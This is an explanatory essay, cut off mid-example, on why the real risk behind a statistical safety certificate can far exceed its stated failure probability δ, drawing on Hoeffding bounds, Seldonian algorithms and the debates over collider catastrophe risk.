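# Why the real risk behind a statistical safety guarantee can far exceed its stated failure probability

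## What it means for a guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ

A statistical safety guarantee is a claim, based on data, about how a system will behave, together with a limit on how often such claims are false. Researchers have built methods that produce these guarantees for insulin dosing, robot controllers and language models. The usual form is "with probability at least 1 − δ, the system respects the limit". The failure probability, δ (delta), is the largest chance, if all assumptions hold, that the guarantee is false because the data were unrepresentative. The nominal confidence level is 1 − δ, so a δ of one in a million gives a nominal confidence of 99.9999%. A certificate is the whole statement, for example "the violation rate is below 5%, with δ = 10⁻⁶".

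No amount of data brings δ to zero, because the data are drawn at random. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the extreme case, in which every draw happens to be the same point. It calls a sample misleading if a bad predictor looks good on it, and δ is an upper bound on the probability of drawing such a sample.

### A test of 10,000 episodes

Suppose a team wants to know how often a system breaks a safety rule. The system might be a delivery robot and an episode one delivery. The team runs n = 10,000 episodes, scores each one 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and counts 200 violations, an observed rate of 2%. The true violation rate μ, the long-run share over all the episodes the system could meet, remains unknown. Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963, limits how far above the observed rate it is likely to lie. In the form that Seldin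 (2026), in *Machine Learning*, gives for scores between 0 and 1:

P(μ − observed rate ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin:

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

With n = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ln(1/δ) is 13.8 and the margin is 0.0263. The team can therefore state, with a nominal confidence of 99.9999%, that the true violation rate is below 2% + 2.63% = 4.63%, and so below 5%.

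The proof uses the independence of the episodes at one step, which matters later. One multiplies the total deviation of the scores from their mean by a constant λ and exponentiates the result. Markov's inequality (a nonnegative quantity rarely exceeds many times its own average) then bounds the probability of a large deviation using the average of this exponential, which is a product with one factor per episode. If the episodes are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, each of which is at most e^(λ²/8). Choosing λ = 4ε yields the bound. Without independence, the proof fails at the step that splits the average of the product. Seldin adds that the bound itself can also fail, since one can construct dependent data whose average never converges to the true mean.

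The one in a million is a probability over the samples of episodes the test could have drawn. If the team repeated the entire 10,000-episode test a million times, with fresh episodes each time, it should expect the bound to be false at most about once. Strictly, this is not a probability about μ, which is a fixed number that either lies below 4.63% or does not. It is also not the chance of a violation in the next episode, which may be nearly 5%.

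Hoeffding's inequality covers every distribution of scores between 0 and 1, and it is very loose for rare events. If the true rate were 4.63%, the actual chance of seeing 200 violations or fewer would be below 10⁻⁴⁰. So if the assumptions hold, this team has very little reason to worry about an unlucky sample. Bounds of this general kind have also held in simulators, where experimenters control the sampling. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares certificates for trained control policies with safety rates estimated from ten million simulated runs per environment, and every certified bound held.

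### Why a tiny δ is cheap

The margin ε depends on δ only through a logarithm. A fixed margin requires n = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) episodes, so dividing δ by a given factor, such as 10, always adds the same number of episodes.

| δ | Nominal confidence level | Margin with 10,000 episodes | Episodes for a margin of 0.0263 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.0122 | about 2,170 |
| 10⁻³ | 99.9% | 0.0186 | 5,000 |
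| 10⁻⁶ | 99.9999% | 0.0263 | 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 99.9999999% | 0.0322 | 15,000 |
| 10⁻¹² | 99.9999999999% | 0.0372 | 20,000 |

Each thousandfold cut in δ requires another 5,000 episodes. Halving the margin takes many more, raising the total at δ = 10⁻⁶ from 10,000 episodes to 40,000. A team that has already run 10,000 episodes can therefore lower δ from one in a million to one in a billion by running 5,000 more, without making its simulator, its code or its understanding of the system a thousand times better.

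The same logarithm appears in learning theory. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that if a learner picks from N candidate rules, one of which is perfect, ln(N/δ)/ε examples are enough to keep its error below ε with probability 1 − δ. With a thousand candidates and a target error of 5%, that is 199 examples at δ = 0.05 and 415 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

### Three assumptions

All of this arithmetic depends on assumptions that the available data do not establish. Three of them appear in nearly every guarantee of this kind.

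**i.i.d. sampling** ("independent and identically distributed") means that every data point is drawn independently from one distribution, the same one the system will meet in use. Independence justifies the product step in Hoeffding's proof. Because the distribution is the same, the μ of the test is also the μ of deployment. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. Deployment can itself change the distribution. In Seldin's example, a model predicts congestion on a network link, operators reroute traffic in response, and the predictions stop being true.

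In robotics, the independence assumption usually fails because data from neighboring time steps resemble one another. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tune a driver warning system with a method that requires only that each new case be exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that every ordering of the past cases and the new one is equally likely. The resulting guarantee is also weaker, because although each dangerous situation has a low probability of going without a warning, the missed warnings may cluster. They argue that clustering hardly matters to a single driver, who will seldom face more than one collision, but that it may matter to a company with a large fleet.

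**Realizability** means that the true data-generating process is one of the method's candidate models. When it is not, the method is misspecified. The 10,000-episode test does not need realizability because it only counts violations, but methods that learn a model of the world and reason from it often need it. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the running example of a learner that predicts whether papayas are tasty from their color and softness, and they ask whether anyone can guarantee that a rectangle on those two axes separates the tasty ones from the rest. One can drop the assumption, but the guarantee then limits only how much worse the learner does than the best candidate in its set, and that candidate may be poor.

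**Correct implementation** means that the running code and the test set-up match the algorithm covered by the proof; any difference is an implementation error. A common error is failing to separate the data used to choose a system from the data used to test it. If a team tries many versions of its robot on the same 10,000 episodes and certifies the one with the fewest violations, that version's count is no longer a fair estimate, even if the team calls those episodes a test set. For M candidates fixed in advance, Seldin corrects for this by multiplying the failure probability by M, so with 1,000 versions, 10⁻⁶ becomes 10⁻³. A team that forgets the correction, or whose script lets test episodes leak into training, will still report 10⁻⁶.

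### How δ enters decisions

δ would matter less if it only decorated reports, but some algorithms use it to decide whether to act. The clearest case is the Seldonian algorithm, which Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, named after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behavior, scaled so that values above zero are unacceptable, and a δ. The designer must then build an algorithm a that, given random data D, satisfies

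P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The typical design splits the data in two, using one part to select a candidate solution and the other for a safety test. The test computes an upper bound on g for that candidate, valid with probability 1 − δ. If the bound is at or below zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the user keeps whatever was in place before. An earlier version of the work, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), explains that the data is split because Hoeffding's inequality needs independent samples, and choosing the candidate with knowledge of the test data would break that independence.

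In the delivery robot example, with a limit of 5% and δ = 10⁻⁶, the safety test passes at 237 violations or fewer. At 300 violations the algorithm returns "no solution found", although 300 would pass at δ = 0.05. A test that demanded certainty would never pass anything. *AI Safety*, the explanatory page of the UMass Amherst group behind the framework, gives this as the reason for letting the user choose δ. Returning "no solution found" is a workable fallback only if keeping the old system is acceptable, and Thomas and colleagues concede that the framework may not suit applications that force some other decision.

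A pessimistic decision rule instead acts on the worst case among the models or values that the data leave plausible at level δ. Treating the robot's rate as 4.63% when the observed rate is 2% is a simple example. The same approach works with models. If the data leave three models of the road surface plausible, and a fast route leads to violations in 1%, 2% or 9% of runs depending on the model, the rule assumes 9%. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) describes a learner of this type, which tries a new control only where its estimate of safety, minus a multiple of its uncertainty, still meets the required level. The proof that it selects only safe trajectories depends on assumptions listed at the start of the proof.

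Such a rule is cautious only within its set of models. If the road has black ice and none of the three models includes ice, the 9% is not a worst case. The rule's safety therefore depends heavily on realizability. Thomas and colleagues make a related complaint about robust optimization methods, which seek acceptable performance across all possible environments. They say most of these methods do poorly unless the user can name a small set of environments that very probably contains the actual one.

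### Quasi-Seldonian algorithms

Hoeffding's inequality is so loose that a truly Seldonian algorithm may need an impractical amount of data before it returns anything. Thomas and colleagues therefore also allow quasi-Seldonian algorithms, which rely on "reasonable but false assumptions". Their standard example is Student's t-test, whose bound is exact only if the sample mean is normally distributed. The central limit theorem makes that approximately true for large samples.

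With 200 violations in the robot's 10,000 episodes and δ = 10⁻⁶, the t-test gives a margin of 0.0067 and an upper bound of 2.67%, while Hoeffding gives 0.0263 and 4.63%. The tighter bound makes the t-test tempting, but it relies on a normal approximation that is least accurate far in the tail, where a δ of one in a million falls. If the true rate were just above 2.67%, the chance of seeing 200 violations or fewer would be about nine in a million, nine times the stated δ. The normal approximation alone causes this error, even with perfect i.i.d. sampling and flawless code. The probability is still tiny, and many users would accept it.

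Thomas and colleagues note that medical research routinely uses such approximations, and they ask designers to state the false assumptions openly, since a user may not know of them. They also say that a designer may not relabel a quasi-Seldonian algorithm as Seldonian by declaring that it applies only where the data are normal, because real data will be only approximately normal. Their own example, an algorithm that adjusts insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient, is quasi-Seldonian, judging by the description in their supplement. Across 200 trials, it never switched to a policy that made low blood sugar more prevalent, while a comparable algorithm without the safety test often did.

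*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to language models, fine-tuning three small ones to be helpful while keeping a measure of harm below a threshold. Training uses an inflated estimate of harm so that the resulting model is likely to pass a safety test on held-out prompts. The method returns the model only if it passes. The main version of the test is a t-test, which makes the method quasi-Seldonian by the 2019 definition, though an appendix offers Hoeffding's inequality as a substitute. The harm scores come from a second model trained on human judgments, so the guarantee limits the average score that model assigns, and limits actual harm only as far as those scores are right.

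For a certificate with δ = 10⁻⁶, the chance of a false certificate is at most one in a million, provided that the sampling was i.i.d., the true process is among the models considered (where the method uses models), and the code and set-up match the proof. The claim examined here is that these conditions fail with probability far greater than δ. If so, δ is the lowest risk one may claim for a certificate, and the actual risk depends mainly on how likely the assumptions are to be false and what happens when they are.

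## The chance that a risk argument is itself wrong

Every published probability is conditional on all its assumptions holding. The people who examined this condition most closely were worried about particle colliders, which smash beams of particles together at nearly the speed of light. From 1999 onwards, physicists wrote a series of papers arguing that two colliders, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) east of New York City and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, would not destroy the Earth. Some of these papers gave very small probabilities of such a disaster. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008; published in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2010), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg asked what probability a reader should hold after seeing one of these estimates.

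### From the published figure to the real one

Call the catastrophe X, and let A be the event that the argument for safety is sound. For a certificate, A means that all of its assumptions hold. A safety study estimates P(X | A), the probability of X given A, because a calculation takes its own correctness for granted. The reader wants P(X). Since the argument is either sound or unsound, the catastrophe can happen in two ways that exclude each other:

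P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one, times the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to each term gives

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

This follows from the axioms of probability, so one can dispute only the numbers that go in. The study supplies just one of them.

In an example from Ord and colleagues, a study puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument very solid and gives it a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶, which brings the total risk to just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the published figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility of a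 flaw.

| P(not A) | P(X given not A) | P(X), if the published figure is 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10⁻³ | about 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | about 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | about 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | about 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |

With P(not A) at one in a thousand, the second term exceeds the first once P(X | not A) passes about one in a million. Beyond that point, refining the calculation hardly lowers the total probability. If the physicists lowered their figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the reader's estimate in the example would still be one in a million.

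Ord and colleagues think one in a thousand is optimistic for P(not A), judging by rates of retraction and of slips in simple calculations. They add that the correction also applies to claims that X is impossible, since P(X) can be above zero even when P(X | A) = 0. The correction is negligible when the published figure is moderate, since it might turn 10% into 10.001%. It also matters little when the stakes are low, so an extra one in a million chance of a house fire doesn't deserve attention, though the same chance of a billion deaths does.

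### Theory, model and calculation

Estimating P(A) requires knowing how arguments fail. Risk analysts commonly distinguish model uncertainty (whether the system is described correctly) from parameter uncertainty (whether the quantities in that description have the right values). Ord and colleagues find this distinction too crude because it leaves out failures of the background theory and mistakes in working out the result. An analyst can put error bars on a quantity such as mass or velocity, but these don't account for mistakes nobody has noticed.

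"Probing the Improbable" splits an argument into theory, model and calculation. If the question is whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, the theory, T, is Newtonian mechanics or general relativity. The model, M, applies the theory to particular bodies, with their positions, velocities and masses. The model also depends on choices about whether to include the other planets and whether the asteroid's inner structure matters. The calculation, C, produces the number. Parameter uncertainty would cover only the positions, velocities and masses.

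Theory and model need only be adequate, meaning that they predict the relevant features precisely enough. Newtonian mechanics is false but adequate for many purposes, and it is inadequate for the orbitals of electrons. The argument is sound if the theory and model are adequate and the calculation is correct:

P(A) = P(T) P(M | T) P(C | M, T)

Ord and colleagues then replace the last factor with the unconditional probability P(C), because a calculation can be right or wrong whatever the quality of its premises. They keep the model's factor conditional because models and theories can fail together. For instance, Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age left out radioactive heat because the physics of his day did not include it.

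The step for C is doubtful. It holds for a given calculation, but a reader who estimates P(C) is judging the people who did the calculation and their software. A hurried team will probably make more mistakes in both modeling and arithmetic, and an elaborate model needs a longer calculation. Computer simulations also blur the boundary between model and calculation. Ord and colleagues mention cases where the discrete equation the computer solves poorly approximates the continuous one in the model.

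Assuming independence has little effect on the total. No matter how the three kinds of failure depend on one another, P(not A) lies between the largest of their probabilities and their sum. If each is 1%, the total is 2.97% under independence and between 1% and 3% under any form of dependence. Dependence matters much more when someone multiplies failure probabilities, as when combining several separate arguments for the same conclusion. Two independent arguments that each fail 1% of the time both fail once in 10,000 cases, but both may fail once in 100 if they rest on the same mistaken premise.

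### The strangelet bound at RHIC

A strangelet is a hypothetical small lump of strange matter, which would contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary matter. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract atomic nuclei, absorb them and grow until it had consumed the Earth. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) derived an upper limit on this risk by looking at exploding stars.

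Dar and colleagues start from cosmic rays, fast nuclei that travel through space and occasionally collide head-on, much as gold nuclei do in RHIC. Let p be the chance that one such collision makes a slow strangelet. Over ten billion years, strangelets would have built up in the gas between the stars, ended up inside new stars and destroyed some of them. Dar and colleagues calculate that a star of the Sun's mass would contain about 10¹⁶ × p strangelets. A typical galaxy has some 25 billion stars and fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years. Astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had added as much as 50% to that rate, so p must be below 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC was to produce 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, which puts the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year.

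Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in the paper. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of a modeling or calculation error, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)³⁰, or about 0.3%, which they say would easily overshadow the risk estimate. But this is the chance that the argument for the bound contains an error, not the chance that the Earth is destroyed. Errors would add as much risk as the bound itself allows only if the chance of disaster given an error reached about one in 1.5 million.

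The physicist Adrian Kent had made the central point eight years earlier, in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000). He argued that nobody can derive a bound from observations alone, and that a bound of p₀ requires at least the same level of confidence in every hypothesis behind it. One hypothesis behind the supernova bound is that strangelets last long enough to reach a star. Strangelets that last between a microsecond and a million years could still destroy the Earth if made at RHIC, but almost none of those made in space would survive long enough to have visible effects. A second group of physicists had drawn bounds from the survival of the Moon, which cosmic rays also strike. Those bounds assume that iron nuclei, or at least collisions that involve iron, are a fair substitute for the gold used at RHIC. If only collisions between gold-like nuclei count,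 the Moon yields no useful bound.

Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) also describes mistakes in how the papers interpreted their own results. Dar and colleagues concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But their bound of 2·10⁻⁹ a year adds up to 1 over that time, so it is compatible with a high probability of destroying the Earth at some point in the run. The first version of the other group's report described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", a phrase the group withdrew after Kent criticised it. Kent's own paper gave that bound as twice its actual size, a copying error that was not corrected until 2015.

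When RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out a deeper flaw in the safety case. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, they argued that the Earth's long survival is poor evidence that such catastrophes are rare, because observers can exist only on planets that have survived so far. Even if disasters typically sterilized a region of space every 10,000 years, the few remaining observers would have an unbroken history like ours.

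Tegmark and Bostrom then looked for evidence free of this bias. For strangelets and black holes, they used the survival of other planets and old stars, whose destruction would not necessarily have affected life here. For vacuum decay, they used the time when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and give no warning. If such catastrophes were common, they argued, almost all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. They concluded that natural catastrophes of this kind strike a given place at most about once in a billion years. Earlier work suggested that colliders trigger them at least a thousand times less often than natural events do, which gave a limit of 10⁻¹² a year for colliders.

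That is 2,000 times lower than the supernova bound, so finding a flaw in a safety argument does not necessarily mean that the real risk is high. However, the two figures come from separate calculations. The supernova bound never relied on the Earth's survival, so the flaw did not affect it.

The corrected argument may also be wrong. Kent (2005), in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, calls it a fundamental error to infer the catastrophe rate from the Earth's formation date. If catastrophes destroy planets at a constant rate, young and old planets are equally likely to survive a given stretch of time, so the formation date gives no information about that rate. The inference works only for a catastrophe that would also have stopped the planet from forming. This objection seems right for strangelets and black holes but weaker for vacuum decay, which would permanently ruin a region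 whether or not it yet contained planets. Kent's other objection is harder to answer. The factor of a thousand shrinks to ten under sufficiently conservative assumptions, and nobody had shown that the chance that those assumptions were true was small compared with 10⁻¹².

### Three arguments about black holes

At the LHC, the worry was microscopic black holes. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), a law review article, traces how the reassurances changed. In 1999, physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future would have enough energy to make a black hole. In 2001, theorists showed that the LHC could make them if space has extra dimensions. CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, replied in 2003 that any such black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a predicted process that no experiment had confirmed. In 2004, Unruh, a pioneer of the theory behind Hawking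 radiation, questioned it.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, respond with an argument meant to hold even if the black holes do not evaporate. They first defend evaporation, which physicists have derived in several different ways. Quantum mechanics also implies that any heavy object will decay unless a conservation law prevents it. No such law applies to these black holes, which should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

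Suppose the black holes are stable anyway. Cosmic rays would have been making them for billions of years, but these would pass straight through the Earth, while some made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. But most of the black holes would start out charged, and matter slows charged objects. The Earth would stop those with masses up to about 7 TeV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass), and the Sun would stop heavier ones, yet both have survived. A stable black hole could therefore be dangerous only if it also lost its charge, and the process that would remove the charge relies on quantum principles like those behind Hawking radiation.

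In their last argument, Giddings and Mangano assume for the sake of argument that the black holes are both stable and neutral. The speed of growth then depends on the crossover radius, the distance below which extra dimensions make gravity stronger. If this radius is less than about 200 ångströms (20 nanometers), the solar system will not last long enough for a black hole to grow significantly. If it is larger, growth could be faster, but cosmic rays would also have created black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them, and those stars would have been destroyed early. Observed lifetimes of a billion years or more rule out any crossover radius above about 15 ångströms. Because the two ranges overlap, every radius is either too small for significant growth or ruled out by the stars' ages, or both. Giddings and Mangano assume the fastest possible growth in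 the Earth and the slowest in the stars, and find "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

Ord and colleagues praise this structure, because each argument covers part of the doubt that the previous one leaves. The chance that all three fail is

P(not A₁) × P(not A₂ | not A₁) × P(not A₃ | not A₁, not A₂)

If each factor were 1%, the product would be one in a million. But evaporation and loss of charge rely on the same quantum principles. If the failure of the first argument raised the second factor to 50%, the product would be one in 20,000. The argument from dense stars brings in more evidence of its own, but it also has weak points. Johnson notes that it uses eight white dwarfs, and that the only observation cited for five of them comes from a single paper. The argument also covers only a certain range of energies. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov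 and Pshirkov, 2016), which examined a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy, recalculated the production and capture of black holes and added astrophysical scenarios that earlier work had not considered.

Giddings and Mangano give no probability of disaster, so Ord and colleagues turn the question around and ask how small the two unknown terms must be for the LHC to be worth running. Some 6.5 billion people were alive at the time. If society accepts at most l expected deaths, then 6.5·10⁹ × P(X) must not exceed l. Since P(X) is at least as large as its second term,

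P(X | not A) P(not A) ≤ 1.5·10⁻¹⁰ × l

If the limit l is 1,000 expected deaths, the product P(X | not A)·P(not A) must stay below 1.5·10⁻⁷. If only one in 10,000 arguments of this apparent quality has a serious error, which they regard as a generous assumption, P(X | not A) must be below 0.15%. They think it overly bold to assume a probability that low without a substantive argument. The limit of 1,000 deaths is also lenient. Kent guesses that most people would tolerate fewer than about ten certain deaths from such an experiment, and a limit of ten lowers the bound on P(X | not A) to 0.0015%. Neither calculation counts future generations.

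### The argument in court

Opponents of the LHC went to court to stop it, which raised the question of how a judge should weigh physics that only a small community can follow. Johnson uses the reasoning of Ord and colleagues because it lets a court assess how reliable an argument is without deciding who is right about the science. A physicist might answer, "If I've made a mistake, then point it out to me." Johnson thinks this reply is fair at a conference but poor in court, where the argument is used to justify exposing other people to a possible danger.

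Johnson proposes that courts examine possible defects in the underlying theory, errors in the work itself, groupthink and self-interest. A court would ask how new the theory is, how long the chain of reasoning is and who would lose a career if the answer were unwelcome. Johnson recognizes that courts could take this skepticism too far. A judge who distrusted all of today's science because astronomers once put the Earth at the center of the universe would have to halt any experiment that anyone challenged. He also accepts that CERN could reasonably argue that general retraction rates are a poor guide to its safety paper because the paper received more scrutiny than the average article. He is agnostic about whether the LHC should stop.

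*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) uses error rates from other fields to put the chance that the LHC assessment is wrong at roughly one in 10 or one in 100, and says that this chance mostly determines the upper bound on the risk. The bound is correct, because P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the assessment is wrong, cannot exceed 1, so P(X) cannot exceed P(X | A) + P(not A). But it assumes that any error in the assessment means the end of the world. Johnson acknowledges that an error would not make the LHC dangerous, and how far a sensible estimate falls below the bound depends entirely on P(X | not A).

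He also reports that physicists stopped quoting probabilities after the trouble over RHIC. CERN's chief scientific officer told a journalist that officials had instructions to say the probability was zero. By the formula above, a claim of zero needs the same correction as a claim of one in a billion, but gives the public less to examine.

### Confidence inside and outside an argument

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, reached a similar conclusion in the essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010). Suppose an election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, and you know nothing else about the race. That number is the model's internal confidence. Your external confidence that the incumbent will win should be much lower, because political scientists build confused models, programmers write bugs and staff mix up the candidates' names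 far more often than once in a billion.

Alexander's account goes further than the bare formula in saying where a failed argument leaves you, which is roughly where you were before you heard it. If the election model is worthless, the incumbent's chance returns to about 50%. Putting the prior probability in place of P(X | not A) gives

P(X) ≥ P(not A) × prior

If you are 99% confident that a safety argument is sound, it can lower your prior probability of catastrophe by at most about a factor of 100, however small its stated failure probability. Someone who first put the chance of catastrophe at one in 1,000 could lower that estimate to about one in 100,000, but no further.

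Johnson quotes a talk by Mangano that put the chance of a certain white dwarf having survived at below 10⁻⁴⁰ if physics allowed the LHC to make dangerous black holes. That figure assumes the argument behind it is sound, and no one can trust an astrophysical argument enough to lower a prior probability by forty orders of magnitude. Several arguments together can lower it further than one can. Three independent arguments, each trusted at 99%, could cut it by a factor of a million, so the main thing to find out is how independent the arguments are.

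### Symmetry, lotteries and pencils

When a published risk is extremely low, allowing for error in the argument usually raises the estimate. P(X) is a weighted average of P(X | A), the published figure, and P(X | not A), so it exceeds the published figure whenever P(X | not A) does. A mistake in the study could also mean that the true risk is even lower than one in a billion, but Ord and colleagues argue that practically any other value is higher than a figure that low. For a published probability close to 1, doubt lowers the estimate instead.

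The complaint is partly right when the published figure is an upper bound, as it was at RHIC. Kent stresses that every calculation in the RHIC papers is consistent with a true risk of zero. A bound that uses a worst-case assumption at each step is usually higher than the true risk, so it may still hold despite a modest error. This is a reason to expect many flaws to be harmless, but a flaw in the theory can invalidate the whole bound.

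The possibility that a lottery model is wrong is no reason to raise a ticket's chance of winning from one in a hundred million to one in a million. Ord and colleagues agree that very low probabilities can be right, and cite the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody could run a lottery otherwise. As Alexander's essay explains, the lottery may be rigged, but a ticket holder has no reason to think it is rigged in favor of that particular ticket. The chance of winning if the argument is wrong, P(X | not A), is then about equal to the chance if it is right, P(X | A), and averaging the two changes nothing. The tiny number is also where the reasoning starts, so no long argument is needed to establish it. The same defense would work for a collider only if destroying the Earth were one of a hundred million equally likely outcomes.

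One objection is that this reasoning would prohibit everything, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems equally likely to end it, so the expected losses cancel. This reply is persuasive for pencils, but it depends heavily on judging which mechanisms are plausible, because the formula itself does not distinguish colliders from pencils. For black holes at the LHC, physicists themselves had published a mechanism. There may still be benefits to weigh against the risk, since Kent allows that collider research has a small chance of leading to a discovery that saves many lives. The objection is hardest to answer if one values the Earth infinitely. Johnson shows that even a one-in-a-trillion risk then has an infinite expected loss, while a risk of zero has none, so the calculation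 cannot be used to distinguish a reckless experiment from a harmless one.

Finally, the paper itself may be wrong. Ord and colleagues accept this and work out the effect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their method is so flawed that readers should take published figures at face value. The reader from their example, torn between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, should then hold

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

which is still a hundred times the published figure. To come within a factor of two of one in a billion, the reader would have to be about 99.9% sure that the method is wrong. They also say that their method could mislead only if decision theory itself had a flaw, and that is too strong. The formula is safe, but a reader can put bad numbers into it.

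### What fixes P(X | not A)

The chance of catastrophe given that the argument has failed is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Ord and colleagues say so too, and their figure of one in a thousand is a supposition. Alexander's answer is to use the prior, which is a good start because it focuses on what we would believe without the argument. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, 2000) makes much the same point. It lists ways to evade its bounds and adds that evading them "does not make dangerous strangelet production more likely". This is correct in the sense that a strangelet is no more likely than it was before anyone considered the evidence from the Moon. But anyone who had lowered their estimate because of the bound must now raise it again.

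What remained in that case was mostly theory. Kent sets out what a strangelet disaster requires:

- strange matter is stable
- negatively charged strangelets can be stable too
- RHIC's collisions can produce them
- a strangelet survives being slowed down
- it then sets off a runaway reaction

Physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three convincing, and the last two would be plausible if those three were true. P(X | not A) is therefore close to the probability of the first three together. If each had a 1% chance, assuming the ones before it, that probability would be one in a million. This is far below the 0.15% that Ord and colleagues thought too bold to assume for the LHC, so a substantive argument of the kind they asked for is at least possible. But this calculation is also an argument, and it could be wrong too.

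The prior can also be too low. Kent warns that the theoretical case and the observational bounds are not independent, because the bounds use theoretical assumptions. If a bound failed because physicists had misunderstood strange matter, the theoretical case would be weaker too, and disaster would be more likely than it seemed before anyone calculated a bound. A dropped factor of two would not affect the theoretical case. So P(X | not A) is an average over possible flaws, weighted by how likely each one is, and a few rare flaws may account for most of it. The selection effect that Tegmark and Bostrom found was a real gap in the argument, but it gave no reason to think colliders were dangerous. But in the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954, the reaction that the designers left out supplied most of the explosion's energy.

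New evidence can lower P(X | not A) even if no one repairs the original argument. According to the *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), RHIC data on how particles form in collisions strongly disfavored the models in which strangelets would form, and supported a thermal model that puts tight upper limits on their production. The review adds that strangelets become less likely as collision energy rises, so the LHC should make fewer than RHIC. A reader who accepts this can lower P(X | not A) for strangelets at the LHC without checking any of the 30 steps in the supernova argument.

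## How much of the real risk δ accounts for

The formula of Ord and colleagues, which splits a risk according to whether the argument behind it is sound, also applies to certificates. The difference is that a certificate supplies only an upper limit, δ, on the chance that an unrepresentative sample has made it false. Let a be the assumption failure probability, the chance that at least one assumption is false. Let h be the conditional failure rate, the chance that the certificate is false given that an assumption has failed. Then

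P(certificate false) ≤ (1 − a)δ + a·h

The sampling term, (1 − a)δ, is the risk from bad luck when the assumptions hold, and the assumption term, a·h, is the rest of the risk. The method supplies δ but not a or h. If a is 1% and δ is one in a million, the assumption term is larger once h exceeds about one in 10,000. The 1% is an illustration, and later sections look at audits and published track records for evidence of its real size.

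### The sense in which δ is a floor

A team that trusts its assumptions completely sets a to zero and claims a risk of δ. Any doubt about the assumptions raises the claimed risk as long as h is greater than δ, which it nearly always is. So δ is the lowest risk a team can claim with this method. The actual risk can be far smaller than δ, because bounds such as Hoeffding's are loose.

In the delivery robot example, the chance that an unlucky sample produces a false certificate is far smaller than δ. With 10,000 episodes, a limit of 5% and δ = 10⁻⁶, the team certifies that the violation rate is below 5% if it counts at most 237 violations. Suppose the true rate is exactly 5%, which would make the certificate false. Independent episodes would then produce 500 violations on average, with a standard deviation of about 22, and the chance of seeing 237 or fewer would be below 10⁻³⁸, at least 32 orders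 of magnitude smaller than δ. The bound is loose here because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance that scores between 0 and 1 can have, about five times the variance of violations at a rate of 5%. If the true rate were 3%, the certificate could not be false, because the rate would in fact be below 5%.

The actual risk does have a lower limit, but it comes from the assumption term:

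a·h ≤ P(certificate false) ≤ (1 − a)δ + a·h

When a·h is one in a thousand and δ is one in a million, the two ends differ by about a tenth of a percent. A tighter inequality than Hoeffding's could change the estimate by at most that much.

### A hundred episodes, copied a hundred times

Suppose a bug in the test script makes the robot repeat the same 100 deliveries, and each one turns out the same way all 100 times. The log still has 10,000 rows, but it holds only 100 independent results. The observed rate can now only be a whole percentage, and the margin is still 2.63 points, so the team issues its certificate if at most 2 of the 100 distinct deliveries are violations. With a true rate of 5%, the probability of that is

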